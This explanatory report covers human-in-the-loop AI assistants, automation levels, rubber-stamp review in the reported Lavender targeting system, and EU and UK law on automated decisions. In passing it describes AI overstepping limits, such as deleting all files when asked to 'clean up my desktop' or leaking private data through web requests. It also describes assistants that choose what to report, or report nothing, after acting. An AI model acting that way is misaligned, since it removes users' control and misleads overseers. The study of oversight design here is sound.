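# Human-in-the-loop AI assistants: advice, action and the responsibility of the user

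## What is a human-in-the-loop assistant, and how does an autonomous decision system differ?

A human-in-the-loop AI assistant helps people with ongoing work but leaves the decision to act to a person. It may search records, diagnose a fault, draft a message or prepare a command, but the message goes out and the command runs only after someone approves. An autonomous decision system selects actions and carries them out without a person deciding on each one. Hospitals, control rooms, offices and IT departments use both kinds, and the same software can often work either way, depending on a setting.

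In this report, an "operational assistant" is any AI system that helps people run ongoing work. Most recent ones have a large language model at their core, a program that produces text in response to text. The model can delete a file or send an email only by issuing a *tool call*, a request to run a command or use another program. The request has a fixed format that includes the command's name and details, such as which file or recipient. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs it and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next step. Because the request and its execution are separate, a designer can put something between them, such as an *approval gate*, a point where the assistant must stop until a person approves or rejects the proposed action.

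Engineers describe these arrangements by the person's position relative to a loop, the repeated cycle of observing, choosing and acting. With a *human in the loop*, an action takes effect only after a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, count as "in the loop" any active involvement in which people give real-time feedback to guide or correct a system's outputs, which would cover a person who corrects a system after it has acted. They add a further category, "human in command", for people who keep ultimate authority over a system, and illustrate it with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety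 risks in a clinical trial. Under the stricter definition, that researcher is in the loop. Their example of a human on the loop fits the definition more clearly. A system processes most reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes the ones it cannot handle to a person, for instance when it is unclear how serious the effect is. This saves a great deal of labour, but a person may never see an error that the system fails to flag.

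### One full disk, three designs

Suppose the disk that holds a company's order database is running out of space. At the present rate it will be full by morning, and the database will stop accepting orders. An assistant that monitors the company's servers detects the trend, searches the disk and finds forty old backup files that take up a third of it. Deleting them would solve the problem, but deletion is permanent, and one of the files may be the only copy of something the company needs. The engineer on call is the *authenticated user*, the person whose identity the system has verified and under whose account the assistant works.

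In the first design, the assistant lists the files, explains why it thinks they are unnecessary and recommends deleting them. It cannot delete anything itself, so the engineer opens her own terminal and deletes the files she agrees about. In the second design, the assistant prepares the deletion command and stops at an approval gate, then runs the command once the engineer clicks "approve". In the third, the assistant deletes the files and sends the engineer a report.

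Now suppose the engineer is asleep. With either of the first two designs, the backups survive, but the company may lose a morning's orders. With the third, orders keep coming in, but the company may lose a file it needed. Which outcome is worse depends on the company and the files, so there is no general answer to which design is safer.

The first two designs keep a human in the loop. The third is a modest autonomous decision system, and it is a little hard to classify because the engineer is out of the loop for any single file but on the loop for the night's work as a whole. Each deletion takes seconds and is reported afterwards, so she cannot stop it, but if she reads the report promptly she can stop the next one.

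The three designs correspond closely to settings in Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's commercial assistant for running services on its Azure cloud (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation described a read-only mode, in which the agent inspects a customer's applications and advises on what to do. According to Microsoft, in Review mode the agent proposes an action and a person approves or denies it, while in Autonomous mode it acts immediately and reports what it did. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production systems and critical infrastructure. The mode, which determines whether the agent must get approval, is separate from the permissions that limit what it can access, and the agent can act only if both allow it.

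Microsoft's *What's New in Azure SRE Agent* promises that, by default, the agent never changes a customer's cloud resources without explicit human approval. The same announcement advertises that the agent can resolve incidents autonomously by following a team's runbooks, which are written procedures for known faults. A buyer therefore learns little from hearing the product called an "assistant". It is more useful to know which actions require human approval and which the agent can take on its own.

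### Ten levels of automation

Engineers had to divide work between people and computers long before language models existed. The best-known scheme comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. Full autonomy was out of reach for such machines, and Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) recount in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that Sheridan and Verplank offered levels of automation as a way to gain some of its benefits. The version below follows the summary of their three-page table in the Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020) and applies each level to the disk problem.

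| Level | Division of work | With the full disk | If the engineer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person performs the entire task | The engineer finds and deletes the files | Files stay |
| 2 | The computer offers options | The assistant lists ways to free space | Files stay |
| 3 | The computer offers options and suggests one | The assistant lists ways and recommends deleting old backups | Files stay |
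| 4 | The computer selects an action; the person chooses whether to perform it | The assistant names the forty files; the engineer deletes them (first design) | Files stay |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves | The assistant deletes after the engineer clicks "approve" (second design) | Files stay |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and performs it unless the person stops it in a given time | The assistant announces a deletion in thirty minutes | Files go |
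| 7 | The computer acts and informs the person afterwards | The assistant deletes and reports (third design) | Files go |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person if asked | The assistant deletes; the engineer learns of it if she enquires | Files go |
| 9 | The computer acts and decides what to tell the person | The assistant deletes and selects what to report | Files go |
| 10 | The computer acts and decides what to tell the person, and whether to tell anything | The assistant deletes and may send no report | Files go |

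The line between a human in the loop and a human on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6. The computer does only slightly more work at level 6, but it no longer needs a person's approval to act. At level 5, it deletes the files only if someone approves, so they survive if that person is asleep, busy or looking at another screen. At level 6, it deletes them unless someone stops it, so the same person's silence counts as consent.

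The protection offered by level 6 depends on how much notice the person gets, and the published wordings differ on this. In the 1978 table, as Johnson and colleagues reproduce it, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed list that later authors copied from one another gives a "restricted time" for a veto. Thirty minutes' notice is plenty at noon but useless at three in the morning if the person is asleep. Johnson and colleagues also observe that the wording implies the person is monitoring the computer the whole time, and that the scheme still has no "stop" function. Its functions are requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. A veto period works only if the notice reaches someone who can use it, and level 6 does not ensure that.

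Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, holds that whether operators should stay in the loop "is not a binary choice" but a debate about which level to use. This seems right as advice to designers, since the levels on each side of the line between 5 and 6 differ a good deal among themselves. But the choice is binary when we ask whether a person decided that these forty files should go. At level 5 a person did, and at level 6 they may well not have.

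The scale's original title also restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", and Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. An assistant that deals with a full disk takes dozens of steps, and its designer can automate some of them more than others.

The word "autonomous" also covers two properties that the scale does not separate. Johnson and colleagues call them self-sufficiency, the ability to operate without outside help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room without assistance is self-sufficient. So is the assistant of the second design, which can find the files, choose among them and delete them unaided, but it is not self-directed because it is not free to begin on its own. In "autonomous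 decision system", "autonomous" means self-directed. A crude script that deletes everything older than ninety days is autonomous in this sense, even though it is much less capable than the assistant.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raises a related objection. It calls a single scale from human control to computer autonomy "mind-limiting" because the scale implies that more automation always means less human control. It proposes treating the two as separate dimensions and recommends designs that are high on both. For the disk, such an assistant could run all the searches, check each backup against newer copies, prepare a deletion that the engineer can undo for a week, and then wait for her decision. The computer would do nearly all the work, and she would have more control than with a list of file names and a terminal.

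### Four stages of a task

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each stage.

A tool can be highly automated at some stages of a task and barely automated at others. *REsCUE*, a tool for executive coaching, picks out notable cues in the behaviour of the person being coached and leaves the coach to work out what they mean and what to ask next. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) rates it at level 10 for acquiring and analysing information and at level 1 for both selecting and carrying out an action. These levels reflect how well people perform each stage, how reliably a machine does, and how serious a mistake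 would be. Coaches, for example, interpret a client's hesitation well, while software does so unreliably.

Aircraft have moved the other way. The same paper notes that automatic collision avoidance is replacing the ground proximity warning, an alarm that leaves the response to the pilot. The newer system, which the paper places at level 7, takes control if the pilot does not. That change is easy to defend where inaction means flying into the ground, but the argument is much harder to apply to the backups, because there the automatic step is the one that nobody can undo.

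In the disk problem, the first two stages are the same under all three designs. The assistant measures the disk, searches it and works out which files are old, all without anyone's approval. The designs differ only at selection and execution. Azure SRE Agent makes a similar division. According to Microsoft, commands that only read, such as one that lists a customer's servers, run immediately without approval, but in Review mode the agent must propose a change, such as restarting an application, and wait for approval. In that mode, the agent is fully automatic at gathering information but operates at level 5 when acting on it. The final stage contains the *commit point*, the step at which prepared work takes effect outside the assistant.

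The early stages can do harm even when a person controls the last one. Johnson and colleagues ask whether supplying options is really a lower level of autonomy than choosing among them if the supplier filters the options and the chooser can't learn about them any other way. An assistant that presents forty backups without mentioning that the company could rent a larger disk for a few dollars has already settled a good part of the decision before the engineer sees the list.

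### Where the phrase comes from

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase "human in the loop" to several lineages that have recently merged. Much confusion about the phrase comes from mixing them up.

The oldest sense of "in the loop" comes from aviation and industrial process control, where the concern is whether an operator follows the machine closely enough to take over from it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the classic approach in industrial plants, which is to automate the process and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. She argued that this may enlarge the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. In this sense, being in the loop means having the attention and skill to take over, which a person at the controls may lack.

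Sheridan's example is Asiana flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot flying had moved the thrust levers to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled airspeed. None of the three people watching the instruments noticed the change. The aircraft lost height and then speed. The crew tried to climb away at 100 feet but failed, and the landing gear and rear fuselage struck the seawall. The crew had made every decision themselves but had lost track of what the automation was doing.

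In the debate over autonomous weapons, "human in the loop" means that a person must authorise a consequential action before the machine takes it. Machine learning has a third sense of the phrase, in which people label data or give feedback that developers use to train a model. Someone in that loop, such as a contractor who labels examples, may have no power over any particular action the finished model takes.

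Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence, may occupy all of these positions at once. The engineer who clicks "approve" has the job of catching a mistake about the backups. She also authorises the deletion, and her click may become training data for the next version of the assistant.

Here, "human in the loop" has the second meaning, permission, and applies to actions of every kind. A human is in the loop if the action waits for a person's decision. This definition is deliberately minimal, so an engineer who approves forty deletions without reading the list meets it, even though she is as far out of the loop in the aviation sense as the crew of flight 214. How well people review what they approve is a separate, empirical question.

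Sheridan found it "murky" who should answer for the result in aviation, where an accident often involves unusual conditions, software not designed for them and a slight misunderstanding by the crew. He asked system developers for clear guidelines allocating authority and responsibility. The last row of the table below therefore shows who each design assumes is responsible, which may differ from what is fair or what a court would hold. In the table, the *deployer* is the organisation that puts the system to use, not the developer that built it.

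| | Assistant with a human in the loop | Autonomous decision system |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the action? | The assistant proposes; the person accepts, changes or refuses | The system |
| Who triggers it? | The person, by performing or approving it | The system, without waiting for approval |
| Who can stop it? | The person, by doing nothing | A person who is watching, if there is time |
| Who answers for it? | The authenticated user who decided | The deployer or the developer, since no user decided on the particular action |

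## Where does advice end and action begin?

In one example, an assistant must get an engineer's approval before clearing a server's full disk. It reads the server's logs, proposes deleting forty old backups, writes the command to delete them, queues the command, runs it, and reports the result. Reading the logs is plainly help and running the command is plainly action, but proposing the deletion, writing the command and queuing it are harder to classify.

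Writing a command to delete forty backup files changes nothing on the server. The command is the same text in a chat window as in a terminal, so nobody can tell from the model's output alone whether it is advice or action. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) write that language models become consequential agents when the software systems around them let their outputs change external state, meaning the condition of anything outside the model, such as the contents of a disk or the balance of an account. The backups are deleted when the command runs, so running it is the commit point.

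If the queue holds the command until the engineer clicks "approve", the command is still only a proposal. If the queue releases the command automatically at two o'clock, the files do not disappear until then, but nobody has to do anything more to make it happen. The engineer may have made her last decision hours earlier, or she may never have made one. Both the commit point and the last step that requires a person are therefore worth finding.

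Asking for approval after a command has run only notifies the user. If an assistant deletes an engineer's files and then sends her a report with an "approve" button, pressing it confirms only that she has seen the report, and refusing doesn't bring the files back. If the assistant had instead moved the files to a holding folder for a week, a "restore" button would let her decide whether to keep them, and they would be permanently lost only when the software emptied the folder.

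An assistant can also ask for approval before its last action and still ask too late. Zhu and Cai list prompts "timed after the meaningful decision has already been made" among the ways human control fails. For example, a job might have two commit points, shutting down a database and deleting the backups. If the assistant shuts down the database as a precaution and asks only before deleting the backups, the engineer can still save the backups, but the company is already losing orders.

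### Four tests

Most steps are less obvious than a deletion. Four questions help to place them:

1. Does anything change outside the conversation between the user and the assistant?
2. Can the change be undone, and by whom?
3. What happens if the person does nothing?
4. Did the person choose this particular act, or only the goal?

Under all four answers, an assistant that can only recommend deleting the backups is giving advice, and one that deletes them and reports afterwards is taking action. The answers differ in the cases below.

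| Case | Change outside? | Undo? | If the person does nothing | What did the person choose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A draft saved in a shared folder | Yes; colleagues can open it | The user can delete the file, but colleagues may have read it | The draft stays in view | To have a draft, perhaps not to share it |
| A web request that carries private data | Yes; another organisation receives the data | Only the recipient can delete its copy | The data has already gone | To get an answer, not to send the data |
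| A purchase placed in a basket | Hardly any | The user can empty the basket | No purchase | The goal; the item only on paying |
| A recommendation that executes unless vetoed | Yes, when the time runs out | Depends on the act | It takes effect | Possibly nothing |

A draft saved in a private folder is only preparation. If the folder is shared, a colleague may mistake a draft price list for the final version and quote from it to a customer before the user has read it. Zhu and Cai count modifying a shared document, sending a message and cancelling a booking as actions that change other people's environment. In a shared folder, the commit point is when the draft is saved, although the user may think it is when the draft is sent.

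A web request is harder to recognize as an action because it looks like reading. Suppose an assistant searches a public website for an error message that includes a customer's name and order number. To request a page, the assistant sends an address, which can contain text. If it puts the whole error message in the address, the website's operator receives the customer's name and order number. A rule that reading never needs approval would allow this. Zhu and Cai point to a related leak, in which a read operation discloses sensitive material to the model itself.

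A test for outside change counts both cases as action if "outside" includes what other people know. Applied strictly, though, it counts nearly everything as action, because almost any search is recorded in somebody's log. It also misses any effect that comes about through the user's own decision, which is how advice normally has its effects.

Reversibility is more useful for judging how dangerous a step is than for deciding whether it counts as an action. Restarting an application is usually easy to recover from, but it is still an action, and customers may lose work while the application is down. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a document of rules for the company's models, gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of tool calls whose effects may be difficult or impossible to reverse. Even when an action can be undone, someone has to notice the mistake in time. Repeating an action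 can also cause problems, because some operations have a new effect each time they run. For example, an assistant that resends an order for a larger disk because it is unsure whether the first order went through may buy two disks.

Zhu and Cai describe delegated authority as a range from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action that changes state. Approval and reversibility are better treated separately. Deleting the backups, for example, is irreversible even when it waits for approval, so it doesn't fit neatly at any of those three points.

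One test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. In the veto case, the system carries out what it calls a recommendation unless the person objects, as at level 6 of the automation scale, so this counts as action. The basket counts as advice, provided that the shop waits for payment. The test doesn't help with the web request, because the person never had a chance to object. It also treats a careless click and a careful one alike, and it can make inaction look safer than it is, since the company loses orders if the disk is left alone.

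The last test separates a goal from the means. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files, which the user didn't ask for. Requests can also fall between a general goal and exact instructions. The engineer might ask for more space, for the removal of all backups older than ninety days, or for the deletion of forty named files. The second request is a rule, and the files it covers can change after she approves it. A command that matches forty files at eleven in the evening may match forty-one at two in the morning, because another backup passed the age limit at midnight. She chose the rule but didn't specifically choose to delete that file. Even when she approves an exact list, the test can't show whether she understood what was on it.

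### Advice that decides in practice

An assistant can leave every act to a person and still determine the outcome. Suppose it wakes the engineer at three in the morning, four minutes before the database will stop, and recommends deleting forty files. The file names are made up of dates and digits, and company policy requires a manager's signature to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. The assistant will change nothing before she clicks, it will leave the files alone if she doesn't respond, and her approval will cover only those forty files. By these three tests, it is only advising. The fourth test, whether she could undo the deletion, does not apply until she has approved it. But she will almost certainly approve it, because she has no time to check the files, nothing to check them against and too little authority to refuse.

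A careful reviewer may accept everything an assistant recommends if the assistant is very good. Its advice is in effect the decision when she would have accepted a bad recommendation just as readily. A record of approvals can't show whether she would have unless somebody knows which recommendations were bad.

The most serious reports of this kind come from the war in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) cited six Israeli intelligence officers. They described an AI system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and therefore possible targets for air strikes. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. The officers said the army did not require them to examine thoroughly why the system had chosen someone, or to look at the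 underlying intelligence, even though the system had a known error rate of about 10 percent.

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain how such a system produces names. It starts with data on a small number of confirmed militants and scores everyone else in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble those militants. The army can then set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a target. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that officers set this threshold. Drawing on a book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, it also lists traits that could raise a score, including sharing a chat group with a suspect and repeatedly changing phones. Setting the threshold is a human decision about a rule, and lowering it adds people whom nobody has yet considered individually.

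One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. If the reported error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of those people would be on it by mistake. Checking only that each person is male would catch few of these mistakes, because a man who merely knows a militant would also pass.

The officers reportedly lacked explanations as well as time. In +972 Magazine's podcast transcript *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham describes the system as a black box whose reasons the officers could not see. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* relays testimony from the Guardian in which one source claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another described constant pressure to produce more targets. According to the same testimony, before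 the war several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that, if the reports are right, such hurried review probably came from fatigue, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the central claims. In a statement to the Guardian, it said that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system in the reports as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently.

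The first part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation examined by Human Rights Watch. In it, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The evidence that reviews took only seconds is weaker. Fortune (2024) noted that the officers were unnamed and that it could not verify their accounts. However, a directive that requires independent examination does not show how analysts worked under pressure.

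More testimony appeared in September 2026 in *NAZA*, a documentary that draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Abraham co-directed the film, so it adds witnesses but not an independent investigation. Woodcock and Rehak also rely on journalists for part of their account of the data Lavender uses.

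*NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that the army published a detailed reply, saying that AI had never independently selected targets and that Lavender was not a list of targets approved for attack. This does not contradict the officers on the main point, since they also describe people giving approval. The army's stronger argument is that the witnesses mostly knew only the early intelligence work, and that legal advisers and commanders reviewed proposed strikes later. *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports that a military official went further, saying that targeting has seven stages and that all the interviewees had served in the first.

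If someone at a later stage rechecked whether each person was a militant, the 20-second check was only an initial filter. If reviewers at later stages assumed the identification was correct and considered only the choice of weapon, the law and the expected civilian deaths, then nobody spent more than 20 seconds checking it. Abraham's source said the 20 seconds came just before a bombing was authorised, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account. Records of the time spent and the number of targets rejected at each stage would settle more of this than further statements from either side.

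Human Rights Watch does not classify these tools as autonomous weapons, because a person separately decides on each attack and carries it out. It argues that they still raise similar problems, since their users cannot check the results and tend to rely on them too much. This seems right for the system the officers reported, because a human was formally in the loop but the machine's advice could still have determined who became a target.

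Speed makes this more likely. According to Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers have said publicly that such tools let them generate as many targets in days as previously took a year. Unless an organisation adds reviewers at the same rate, each target gets less attention. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* also links rapid generation of targets to rapid authorisation.

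None of the four tests addresses the problem of scale, because each looks at one act at a time. In the opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, which accuses Israel of genocide, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that when approvals take seconds, a signature on each strike reveals very little about who is dying or how many. The point about scale does not depend on the accusation. Zhu and Cai make it about ordinary software, where a series of individually permitted tool calls can add up to something that nobody would have permitted. For example, an engineer who approves the deletion of one old backup each night may have none left after forty nights.

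Zhu and Cai therefore assess a whole configured system, *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*), where *M* is the model, *H* the software that manages its tools and approvals, *E* the environment in which it acts, and *U* the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The reviewer's time has no symbol, but it can change whether the assistant is advising or deciding, even when everything else stays the same. The engineer can use the assistant's recommendation as advice if she has an hour to review forty files and an index of what each backup contains. If she has four minutes to review four thousand files, the same assistant with the same "approve" button has in effect made the decision for her.

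## When does the law treat a recommendation as a decision?

Some laws apply only when no person has really made the decision, so courts and regulators have had to decide how much a person must do for a decision to count as human. Most of their answers concern decisions about people, such as those on loans, jobs and benefits. Deleting forty backup files would not normally raise the question, because it isn't a decision about a person. In the European Union, however, a credit score can legally count as a decision even when a bank employee signs the loan refusal.

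### The three conditions of Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions. The leading case on it is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The case, usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the credit agency involved, sets out three conditions that must all be met for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects on a person or affect that person in a similarly significant way.

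The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The CJEU reads the word broadly, partly because the regulation's preamble says that a decision may include a "measure". The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

The condition about automated processing covers profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone from personal data, for instance to predict their health, reliability or performance at work. The word "solely" is difficult because a literal reading would let an organisation avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" at the end.

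In a recent case against Uber, the Dutch data protection authority found no human decision at all, so the case did not depend on that problem. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. The case covers events between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine.

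The condition about effects excludes many minor decisions. British law uses the same phrase, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives examples in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It counts refusing a visa or a benefit as a legal effect, and says refusing credit or a job can be similarly significant. A video service's choice of what to recommend next usually is not, although it can be for children or others at particular risk.

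When all three conditions hold, Article 22 prohibits the decision, and the person affected does not have to object first. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, including a way for the person to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right to an explanation was the practical issue in SCHUFA.

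### SCHUFA and the argument that a score is only preparation

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how likely people are to meet their financial commitments. It estimates this from data on groups of people with similar characteristics, assuming that each person will behave as the group did.

A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors it used and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

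This argument is reasonable, because SCHUFA does not lend money or refuse loans, and two banks could give different answers to two people with the same score. On this view, a score, like a surveyor's valuation of a house, is preparation for a decision that only the bank makes. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

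The CJEU answered that the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA produced that probability automatically. The score had a significant effect because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its score. The bank might have to explain, but it generally would not have the information, so OQ could have been unable to get an explanation she was entitled to.

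The CJEU applied the word "solely" to the calculation of the score, which happens before any bank employee becomes involved. What the employee does matters to a separate question, whether the score had a determining role in the outcome. A bank therefore can't take the score outside Article 22 just by having someone sign each refusal.

The judgment does not specify how often a lender must follow a score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) observes in a critique, it is less clear that a score can be a decision at all, and the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The CJEU did not investigate that behaviour itself. Its argument about the gap also depends on the applicant, the agency and the lender being separate parties. The argument has less force if a bank calculates its own scores, because the bank then has the information that OQ could not get from her lender.

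### Proving that the score decided

The judgment moved the dispute from what a score is to how a particular lender used it. How the lender used the score is hard for the applicant to prove, because she sees the refusal letter but not the employee's screen.

German courts disagreed about how much an applicant must show to establish that a score decided her case. A regional court in Bayreuth, in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), applied a rebuttable presumption that a business which pays for an agency's scores relies on them decisively. The higher regional court in Nuremberg, in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), held that it was not enough that a score might have influenced the decision. Munich's higher regional court, in OLG München (2025), also put the burden on the applicant, holding that people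 who want to stop automated scoring must give specific grounds for saying that a decision in their own case rested solely or decisively on the score.

In February 2025, the CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation. In a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the agency claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's rights. Janal (2026) complains in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that German civil courts nevertheless carried on mostly as before, with new arguments for their old position.

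Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA won all four appeals at the Federal Court of Justice on 21 October 2026, but that the court's reasoning partly favours consumers. If a score really determined whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed those ratings against each other, and it cannot refuse simply by calling its method a business secret. The judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. They sent the cases back to Dresden, where the court must examine the scores one by one and the claimants must make two of their requests more precise.

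The Federal Court also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers SCHUFA's "base score", which the company calculates only for consumers themselves. This follows the logic of the SCHUFA judgment, since such a score seems unlikely to determine any lending decision. But it also means people may get an explanation only after a score has harmed them. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), warns against dismissing the rulings as out of date just because SCHUFA is already replacing its old scoring model.

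Under this approach, the same score can be a decision at one bank and only information at another. SCHUFA cannot tell which from its own records, because it depends on how each bank uses the score. The distinction is easier to draw if software applies the score. In an Austrian case published by gesetzefinden.at (2026), a mail-order company's system could automatically refuse to let a customer pay by instalments or on account if the score was too low.

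### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act also lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

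The consequences are milder than in the EU. A British organisation may generally make significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

According to the ICO, a person is meaningfully involved if they:

- review the decision at a point when they can still affect the outcome;
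- are able to influence it;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind it.

For a decision about a person to count as human, the ICO expects someone to review that person's case before the decision is made. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks are still automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO regards this as a human decision. In another, a bank's software decides whether to raise a customer's credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer objects. The ICO regards that decision as automated because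 the review comes after it.

The timing of human review matters because the review has two legal roles, as LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must also carry it out to comply with data protection law. An appeal to a human can therefore be a required safeguard without making the original decision a human one.

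These criteria are still provisional. The ICO published them as draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says they will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The contents list of Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) still listed an article on what to expect from the code.

The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. If an official approved every recommendation unread, the decisions would not count as entirely automated, because the official could have rejected them. Under the general test, the official's approval would probably count as a token gesture.

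Under the general test, the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply once a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the result, as Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. For public authorities, Huq proposes to fill this gap with a duty to take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer the legal question. The court set out this duty in a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A minister had ordered the local council to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools because he doubted that it could select pupils for them in time. Teachers had threatened not to help, but the minister had not established whether the council could manage without them.

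Huq argues that an official who relies on AI should therefore inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. This extension is sensible because an official who knows nothing about a system's errors has little basis for relying on its advice. It may not help many claimants, though, because courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, questions whether that standard is demanding enough for AI. The duty also binds only public authorities, so it would not help someone refused a loan by a private bank.

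### The AI Act: classifying the system before anyone uses it

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as selecting job applicants, assessing eligibility for public benefits and judging creditworthiness. The classification depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do, so the provider has to determine it before anyone follows or ignores a recommendation.

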